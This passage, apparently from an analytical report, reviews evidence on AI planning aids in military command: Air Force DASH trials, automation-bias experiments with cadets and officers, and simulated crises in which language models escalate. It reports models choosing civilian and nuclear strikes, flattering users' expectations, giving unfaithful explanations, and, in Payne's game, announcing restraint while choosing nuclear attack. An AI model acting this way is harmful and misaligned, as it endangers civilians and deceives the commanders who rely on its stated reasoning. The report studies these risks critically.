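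The score also contains judgements about what a victory is worth. The software gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed. It loses 0.5 for each of its own soldiers killed, and another 5 if the whole squad dies. If each squad has ten soldiers, and the small scores for movement are ignored, an attack that kills all ten enemies and loses nine friendly soldiers earns 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5 points, while holding back until time runs out earns nothing. A victory with fewer losses would score higher, but if none is available, the software will learn to make the attack that leaves one survivor. Some objectives might justify that, but a commander ought to make that choice, and here a programmer has already made it by setting the scores.

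*WARBENCH* (2026) warns that software built to maximise enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat old mistakes about attrition. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) describes the best-known case, the Pentagon's use of enemy dead to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders there had thought the measure effective. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major who uses COA-GPT as a case study, argues that no formula captures morale, leadership or luck, but does not reject the use of numbers.

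The result also depends on how well the simulated enemy responds. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) tested simple computer-generated plans in 50 invented scenarios. When the enemy had a single random response, the friendly side won 46 of the 50 wargames. When the enemy could draw eight responses and use the best, the friendly side won 41. On the study's separate score for plan quality, the friendly plans went from slightly better than the enemy's to slightly worse. The friendly side still won most of the wargames with slightly worse plans, which suggests that the wargame favoured it for some other reason. The study used no language model, but a plan from any source can look good against one response and worse against several. The South Korean design tests its candidate plans only against the most likely enemy response.

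An alternative is to grade the plan itself. *MA-Bench* (2026) points out that Goecks judged COA-GPT by the outcome of simulated fights rather than by whether its plans were correct under doctrine. It supplies yes-or-no criteria, each citing the Pentagon's joint planning manual, and penalises critical omissions more heavily. These criteria can show that a plan omits fuel supply, but not whether it would surprise an enemy.

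Even a simple simulation would help the division staffs that skip war-gaming, since it could at least show that two units will need the same bridge at the same time.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is the best-documented series of trials of planning tools with military users. The users are battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, teams of programmers build a tool for one part of the battle managers' work and revise it as they try it out. FRESH's developers worked in much the same way but took months over each version.

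The first sprint, in April 2025, covered deciding which actions were possible and permissible against a given target. The Air Force reported that decisions came seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made unaided. According to ExecutiveGov, the battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The TADMUS researchers had varied the order of their trials to guard against this.

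DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, by a reporter who watched part of the event, when a task arrived, the tool produced a ranked list of available weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose one. The crews tested the tools in 45-minute simulations, often with the programmers sitting beside them.

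The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced thirty times more options than people did alone. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to read one tool's output. People would probably look only at the top of the list, so the tool's ranking would determine which solutions they saw.

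Published accounts differ on how much faster the machines were than the human staff. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, told DefenseScoop that they were sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Claude's figures also imply that it produced about three times as many plans, not thirty. The two officers may have been describing different tools or different runs.

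Claude added that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. By the official account, the software made errors about as often as people did, and a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

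In Claude's example the tool left out a relevant fact, much as the rule for airliners in the first section left out diversions. "Hallucination" usually means that a model has invented something, which this tool did not do. Claude's remedy would have been familiar to a knowledge engineer: "You've got to make sure that all the right factors are included." He blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to do better. More time would help with factors that somebody thinks of. Breaking Defense notes that subtle errors such as this omission are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

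### 97 per cent against 48

At DASH-3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British battle managers had to produce whole courses of action. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an air strike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base, to unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that the software produced plans in less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

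The Air Force judged the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* names the judges, gives their criteria or says whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Without criteria like those in *MA-Bench*, outsiders can't tell whether a "viable" plan was good or merely would not fail outright.

It is also unclear whether a language model wrote the winning plans. The Air Force did not identify the companies. According to Breaking Defense, it had called the tools in the first sprint "agentic AI". In Warrior Maven's *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting Attack From 10 Minutes to 10 Seconds*, Ohlund mentions "agentic workflows, large language models, et cetera" when discussing the year's results. Henley mentions language models as a possible source of hallucinations, though Ohlund's team observed none.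 Some of the tools probably used language models, but the 97 per cent figure could have come from a conventional optimisation program or a mixture of the two.

The figure is also the score of the best of seven teams, and the Air Force did not publish the other six scores. Picking the highest score afterwards favours whichever team was lucky. If seven tools were all 80 per cent reliable and judges examined 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 90 per cent by chance alone. Such luck cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but a fair comparison would match a typical tool with a typical crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

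The human participants also worked under handicaps, Ohlund told Breaking Defense. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of how well each missile or jammer worked, and people forgot or misremembered some of the material. The winning company had prepared its data thoroughly by putting all the figures into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages for its software. This preparation was a modern form of knowledge engineering, and it is not included in the machine's time that is compared with the humans' 19 minutes.

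The result is still informative, because tired people would also face unfamiliar problems in a real war, and remembering every number in a briefing is an advantage. It supports using such tools for problems that cut across specialties, when someone has organized the data beforehand. It is weaker evidence of how the tools would compare with an experienced crew on its usual work.

The 97 per cent figure is also not evidence that developers had fixed the fault Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. A tool could therefore handle a closed airfield and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

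Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting a course of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A staff would probably use them as starting points too, but the published percentages only compare machines with people, so they don't measure how much such a draft helps a staff.

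### Joining the tools together

DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes how, in May 2026, the Air Force connected three kinds of tool it had previously tested separately. The first identified and categorised what was in the area, the second matched it with available weapons or other capabilities, and the third drafted courses of action. Different companies had built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tools they finished five or six in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data when he spoke.

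When tools are chained together, their errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time. A mistake by the first is probably the hardest to notice, because the other two use its output without checking it. Crew members aboard *Vincennes* similarly treated the label "F-14" as fact.

The Air Force now plans harder tests. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), an account of a later sprint, Ohlund says future scenarios will be ambiguous and have no perfect answer. These scenarios will be more realistic, but expert judges may disagree about which plans are viable, and a single percentage will mean less.

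### Officers who did not need the tool

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a language-model tool to a small number of students in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a teacher and a graduate of the college, describes what happened, drawing on surveys and the vendor's record of how often students used the tool.

Students used it most in mission analysis, the early step in which a staff gathers ideas about the problem. They used it less when developing and comparing courses of action, although the few who kept using it said its answers were better at that stage. Chapa and Cantu suspect that these students were the ones who had learned to get good results. Many of the others were keen at first but had little experience with such tools, and they became frustrated when they could not get useful answers from their prompts.

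Students were far less inclined to use the tool when they worked in their own specialties. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to use it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner than when he was working on artillery. In the last and largest exercise, many students held posts in their own specialties and felt little need to consult the tool. Those who did often got answers they already knew. Students also tended to ask one another rather than the tool.

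Chapa and Cantu conclude that staffs should reorganise around the tool, with prepared prompts and fixed points at which planners must compare their work with its output. This would increase the tool's use, but it is unclear whether it would improve the plans, because the college did not compare the quality of plans made with and without it. Experienced officers who ignore redundant advice may be using their time well.

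The case for prepared comparisons is stronger when planners are working outside their own field, which is also where they most want the tool. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, said that he automatically thought of aircraft when he needed to investigate something, and that a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. A tool that suggests a satellite gives him an option he would not have thought of, but he is poorly placed to notice if it has chosen the wrong one. The artillery officer could have caught the tool's mistakes about artillery, but he hardly consulted it on that subject.

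## 2022–2026: Experiments on whether officers over-trust AI advice

The DASH trials counted how often planning tools were wrong, but their published results do not show how often battle managers accepted a wrong answer. Measuring this requires a task with a known answer and an aid that sometimes gets it wrong. Mosier and Skitka ran such tests in the 1990s with students and airline pilots. Since 2022 several teams have run similar tests on military tasks, some with cadets and soldiers. The military participants resisted the machine's advice more often than research on automation bias would suggest, but none of these experiments let them hold a conversation with the machine.

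### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then identified aircraft in ten more pictures, with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. After each answer, a "team member" usually offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They randomised both the description and whether the advice was right.

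Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of this scale, 25 per cent for people with some background in AI, and 16 per cent for people at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot can tell when to question it.

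The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. About half of the advice was correct, so many of the people who changed their answers were right to do so. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the fall at the high end of the scale depends on a small minority.

Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Some of their changes of answer corrected a mistake and others spoiled a right answer. Corrections made up about half of these changes among participants with the least AI background and nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowing about AI may have helped participants choose which advice to take, but people who know about AI may also be more careful in general.

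### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the easier pictures, in which a careful participant could check the advice.

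| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials, and civilians in 143 of 1,592. But those totals include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people follow bad advice. If half of the trials had wrong advice, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time (20 of 258) and civilians about 18 per cent (143 of 796). The paper's regression, which counts only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, gives nearly the same figures.

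The paper labels the failure to switch to correct advice "algorithm aversion" and concludes that this was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The counts cast doubt on that conclusion. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easy pictures, and about four in nine came with AI advice, for a total of roughly 524 trials. The paper's total of 516 is so close that it must include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The advice was correct in about 258 trials, and the paper counts 229 of these, or 44 per cent of the 516, as aversion. Cadets who had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often. They probably already had the right answer in most of these trials, so the 44 per cent figure does not show how often cadets reject good advice.

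### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, made the cadets more discerning, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Their regression offers little support for the role of AI teaching, since a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

Skill at the task may be a simpler explanation. With only two possible answers, the civilians' practice score of 52 per cent is about what guessing would produce. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, especially from a source described as extensively tested. The cadets' advantage remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but those scores are a rough measure of skill because they rest on only five pictures. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used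 a chatbot. The researchers consider this gap in time unimportant because identifying aircraft from pictures does not depend on technical knowledge.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the survey described the adviser as having "extensive testing and training" and 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in training. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' greater reliance on the well-tested adviser as well-judged trust. The response was sensible, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the one still in training. An officer who relies on a product's test record can be misled in the same way if the record is incomplete or the tests were too easy.

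Having to give their own answer first may also have protected participants from bad advice, because they had something to compare it with. A planner who asks a model for a first draft does not. The experiment also could not measure omission errors, a particular risk for staffs that use AI to sort through reports. The cadets were not tired, frightened or responsible for anyone's life.

### Soldiers deciding whether to shoot

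Two other experiments used tasks closer to combat. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. The cadets watched short films through the sight of a remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot a stranger approaching their colleagues. Some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

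Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, but the object the stranger carried did. In one set of films, cadets were much more likely to choose wrongly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. Correct labels might have helped them there, but did not measurably improve their decisions overall.

The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see the stranger themselves. Nobody in the combat information center aboard *Vincennes* could see the airliner, so the crew there had less to check the label "F-14" against. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

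For the larger experiment, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross reconstructed a targeting aid that the Israeli military had used. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid, especially if many bystanders might be harmed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that more detailed information removed the difference and that the team found no automation bias, but he warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

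The result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to a colleague's. It is less clear that they were wrong to approve fewer strikes on the aid's advice, since that is a mistake only if the strikes were justified. Similarly, an explanation that raises approval to the level for human advice is an improvement only if it helps soldiers tell good recommendations from bad ones. If it makes both more acceptable, they will approve more mistaken strikes.

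### What serving officers say they trust

Cadets have little experience of command, but Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly 100 responses. Each officer rated several versions of an imaginary AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. The versions differed in nine respects, such as precision, human control and the number of civilians killed.

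On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise versions and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was 0.68 when people kept some control and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Lushenko argues that these answers contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The answers show that officers think about the conditions of use, but what people say about trust can differ from what they do, as it did among the airline pilots who received a false fire warning. Officers may also use technology they distrust, as the title of Lushenko's earlier article (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, implies.

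The survey also measures trust in advice only indirectly. The officers rated a technology used on the ground, in the air or in space for tasks such as carrying out strikes and relaying communications, although Lushenko presents the results as evidence on strategic decisions. An officer who trusts a drone to relay messages might still distrust a program that recommends a campaign plan.

Lushenko also cites research suggesting that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others use it. In a headquarters, the example of others could matter as much as an officer's own opinion of the tool. A planner may accept a tool's draft because the chief of staff does, and an experiment that tests people one at a time cannot detect that.

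### When the aid is nearly always right

A better aid can make its users less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People probably stop checking a reliable aid because they rarely find anything wrong.

Suppose one aid gives 20 wrong recommendations in 100, and its wary users follow a fifth of them. They make four bad decisions. A second aid gives only two wrong recommendations in 100, but its users follow 90 per cent of them, so they make 1.8 bad decisions on average. The second aid is still better unless each of its errors does more than about twice as much harm. That could happen if the easy errors have disappeared and the remaining ones occur in unfamiliar situations, such as a surprise attack.

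Lyell and Coiera's finding makes the West Point result less reassuring. The advice there was right only about half the time, and the description of the adviser varied from picture to picture, so the cadets never got used to a reliable aid. Skitka's students, whose aid was usually right, followed most of its wrong instructions. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the difference in results is consistent with Lyell and Coiera's review. A better test would be to give officers a good planning tool for several months before introducing an error.

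### What conversation changes

In the aircraft experiments, the advice was a single sentence, and participants could not question it. An adviser built on a large language model writes several paragraphs, answers objections and suggests what to ask next. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) reviews research, mostly with civilians, on how these features affect users. It defines overreliance as behaviour, such as accepting a wrong answer, rather than a feeling of trust.

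Some argue that fluent language makes a model seem competent. Citations, an orderly structure and a confident tone also make it look expert, and it may present an invented fact in the same tone as a real one. In one American case, lawyers filed a brief with six court decisions that a model had made up, even though they were working in their own field and could have looked the cases up.

Models also tend to agree with their users. Suppose an intelligence officer expects an attack from the north and asks a model what evidence points that way. The model may produce a persuasive list, and the officer may take it as independent support even though the list mostly reflects the question. That could strengthen the kind of expectation that can lead to scenario fulfilment. The TADMUS display listed the evidence on both sides automatically, but an officer using a model has to think to ask for the opposing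 case.

Knowing more about AI may not protect people in these conversations. RealKM (2025) describes two studies in which 240 and 452 civilians used AI to solve logic problems from the American law-school admission test. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which weak performers overrate themselves and strong ones underrate themselves, disappeared. People who knew more about AI were more likely to overestimate how well they had done. But Horowitz and Kahn's most knowledgeable participants were the least likely to change their answers after AI advice. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Someone may know when to reject a one-line identification and still mistake a chatbot's reasoning for their own.

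Overreliance is also harder to measure in a conversation. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, but a plan may have a sound route, a poor reserve and a doubtful estimate of the enemy. An officer might correct the reserve but accept the estimate. Counting how often officers followed the advice would not capture this, so a useful experiment would have to plant specific errors and record which ones the staff found.

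### Reasons that may not be the real ones

An expert system's trace listed the rules that had produced its conclusion, but a language model's explanation is not guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls an explanation plausible if it makes sense to a reader, useful if it helps the reader decide, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may give users unjustified confidence and hide the cause of an error.

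A model might recommend a southern route with the explanation that the northern bridge is too weak for tanks. The officer confirms that the bridge is weak and accepts the plan. But the model may have chosen the south because most of its training examples went round that side, and it would have done so even if the bridge had been strong. In that case, the officer has checked a fact that did not affect the recommendation.

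Sun describes one family of methods that can help here, in which researchers remove or replace part of the input and see whether the output changes. A staff could do something similar by telling the model that the bridge is strong and asking again. If it still recommends the south, the bridge was probably not decisive. The staff would have to repeat the question several times because a model's answers vary by chance. They also could not test every reason in a long plan this way.

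### Making users check

Skitka found that telling people to check does little. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get users to examine an answer critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues discuss adding steps that slow the user down and showing how likely an answer is to be correct. A program might explain just its preferred answer if its confidence is high, and also describe alternatives if its confidence is low. This depends on reliable confidence estimates, which language models cannot yet produce. A warning that appears only when confidence is low would miss the errors a model makes with high confidence.

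Another measure, suggested by the aircraft experiments, is to have officers write down their own estimate before they see the machine's. In a headquarters, one planner could do this while another works with the model, and the two could then discuss any differences. This would take longer, and the first planner's estimate would help only if that planner knew the subject. West Point's experimenters did not compare this order with the reverse, so how much it protects against over-trust remains uncertain.

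More human control is not always safer, either. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, cites the Navy's instruction that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The computer handles the launch better than they do, and correcting it makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and that armed forces should instead use testing, training and doctrine to shape how people work with it. The Navy can set such a firm rule because catapult launches are much the same each time, but a staff planning against an enemy has no comparable record to show when it should leave the model alone.

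## 2024–2026: How large models advise in situations outside doctrine

An officer deciding when to overrule a machine needs to know when its advice is unreliable. An expert system's advice became unreliable in situations its written rules did not cover. A large language model handles many situations that nobody planned for, but it still fails in some, and its failures are harder to see than an expert system's.

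### What broad training has improved

A large model accepts almost any question and can combine law, weather, supply and politics in one answer. Officers can also tell it about a new circumstance and get revised advice at once.

The best language models of late 2026 do well on reasoning tests built from unfamiliar puzzles, which they could not do by repeating remembered answers. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, therefore go too far when they argue that such models can only extend patterns from past data, while commanders must reason about cases without precedent. But a puzzle has fixed rules, whereas an enemy changes the problem partway through to defeat the solver and may also supply false information.

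### A surrender offer put to two advisers

In a hypothetical case, a brigade is defending a river, and its headquarters has a program that recommends responses to enemy movements. Forty enemy vehicles halt eight kilometres away with their guns pointing backwards. Their commander radios that the unit wants to surrender and asks for a safe route through the minefield.

A rule base might have two rules about enemy columns:

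- If a column is advancing and is within ten kilometres, then recommend artillery fire.
- If a column is withdrawing, then recommend sending scouts to follow it.

The halted column matches neither rule, so the screen shows no recommendation. This is unhelpful, but the staff can see that they must decide without the program. Ten minutes later the column drives slowly towards the river to surrender. The first rule now fires, and the program recommends shelling the column, which the law of war forbids. The program's trace lists the column's movement and distance but not the radio message, because the database has no field for radio messages.

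A large model can read the message along with the other reports. It identifies the offer to surrender, warns the staff not to fire, and writes a plan with a halt line, a place to leave weapons and a route through the mines. This advice is far better, but the model may have taken the route from an old map, and it may have assumed that the offer is genuine because the officer asked how to receive the surrender. If the officer had asked whether the offer was a trick, the same model might have made an equally persuasive case for keeping the guns ready. The sound legal warning, the outdated route and the unexamined assumption would all look equally reliable on the well-organised page the officer sees.

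The rule base gave no advice while the column stood still, which was a useful warning. Once the column moved, the program's advice was as confident as the model's and more dangerously wrong. The large model's advice therefore fails completely in fewer cases, but the staff have to find the weak parts of an answer that is mostly good.

### Putting models in charge of imaginary countries

Researchers began testing language models in simulated crises soon after the release of ChatGPT. The best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had models govern eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. One model controlled all eight countries in a run, and another summarised the consequences. The researchers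 ran each of five models ten times in each of three opening situations. They scored each action by its severity, from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

All five models escalated at first, and none later moved significantly towards peace. In runs that began without a crisis, GPT-3.5's average daily escalation score per country rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training in safety and following instructions, used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions and justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

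These results are out of date. The models are from 2023, and the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 shows how much such behaviour depends on training. The models also made the decisions themselves, with no officer to reject them, and no people played the same game for comparison.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, the 2025 benchmark of legal and moral risk, adapted the same simulation to study the choice of targets. It reports 90 runs in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 controlled six countries during an air war. The available actions included strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 chose at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth.

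Those figures make the problem look more common than it was, because each run offered many chances to choose badly. Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns could take up to 252 actions. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, or about 1.4 per cent of that maximum, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. Staff reviewing a model's plan would probably notice a strike on a hospital, but they might have more trouble with "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which soldiers and civilians share. All three models chose about 15 to 17 of these per run. Whether such a strike is lawful depends on details that the simulation left out, such as how much the enemy relies on a bridge and who is crossing it.

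Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These estimates are rough, because the casualty figure for each type of target comes from only three past attacks. Still, the rise suggests that testers should follow a model through a long crisis instead of asking it one question. In this benchmark, too, the models made the decisions themselves and there were no human players. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now more than two years old, and Gemini 2.5 is more than one.

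### Comparisons with people

Without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a model escalates more than officers would in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams drawn from 107 national-security experts with language models simulating such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts' and models' choices agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a team's actions directly or had the model write out the team's discussion first. In the written discussions, the simulated players hardly responded to one another, and their backgrounds and preferences did not affect the outcome as they would in a real team.

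The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan crisis game that the institute, part of George Mason University, staged in December 2023. A human council and an AI council each faced the same human team playing China. The institute reports that the people kept escalating while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation, which is the opposite of what Rivera's results might suggest. This was a single game with a model that is now about three years old, so it proves little about people or models, but it does count against any simple claim that language models are more warlike than people.

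*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent models with business students at American universities. The students had played four exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The researchers gave the same briefings and options to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, all roughly a year old or less by December 2026.

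The models matched the students' choices between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. In the second round, the models therefore matched the students about as often as random picks would have.

Part of the fall occurred because the wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had only one round and so raised only the first figure. The students were not commanders, and their choices can't be treated as correct answers. The comparison shows that models and people agree less as a crisis develops, but it can't show which of them to follow.

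The models' explanations may also lead an officer who judges advice by its tone to underestimate how forceful it is. Solopova and colleagues found that all six models mostly justified their actions in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, but every model's actions became significantly more severe between the first round and the second.

### Scarce data and an opponent who changes

Some of the difficulty lies in war itself. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic successfully began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Weather forecasters have enormous amounts of data and well-understood physical laws, yet they can predict reliably only about a week ahead. Forecasters of uprisings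 have a few hundred examples at most. Enemies also hide their most valuable weapons, so commanders have the least data about the weapons they most need to understand.

More data would not remove all the uncertainty. A person who has tossed a coin a thousand times knows that it is fair but still cannot predict the next toss. The paper's title alludes to King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and lost his own empire.

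A large model is trained on far more writing about war than any program built for one kind of prediction, which weakens the argument about scarce data. That training does not help much against an opponent who deliberately builds up a false pattern. The most relevant test, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), simulated 21 nuclear crises between two fictional powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the opposing leaders. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and a random accident sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

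The models often predicted their opponents' moves well. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 usually held back in these games and lost all four it played against the other models. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight, and it used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game.

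The other models had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 and did not foresee the change. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On what proved to be the last turn, Gemini cited this record and forecast at most a large conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. This was close to GPT-5.2's choice, a final nuclear warning, but another accident changed the outcome.

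An adviser that behaved like this could give its user the right warning and then make a recommendation that did not account for it. A commander who read only the forecast would miss the danger, though a staff officer might catch it in the full assessment.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne considers this evidence that the nuclear taboo has little influence on the models. The rules of the game may also have contributed, because territory went to whichever side escalated further and a large enough lead won the game, so holding back usually meant losing. Payne also acknowledges that the scenarios varied along with the deadlines, which makes the effect of the deadlines hard to isolate.

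No people played Payne's game, so it doesn't show that human leaders would have been more restrained under the same rules. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, makes a related objection to some of the wider commentary on the study, that games between language models provide data about the models and not about how people behave in a crisis. Data about models are the right kind for judging an AI adviser, but the models in this game were again in command rather than advising. By December 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were about a year old and Claude Sonnet 4 about eighteen months.

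### How much the wording matters

A rule base gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, but a language model's answer can depend as much on how the user words the question as on the facts. The answer may change even when the user repeats the same conversation, as Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, noticed when they asked Microsoft Copilot about military uses on two different days.

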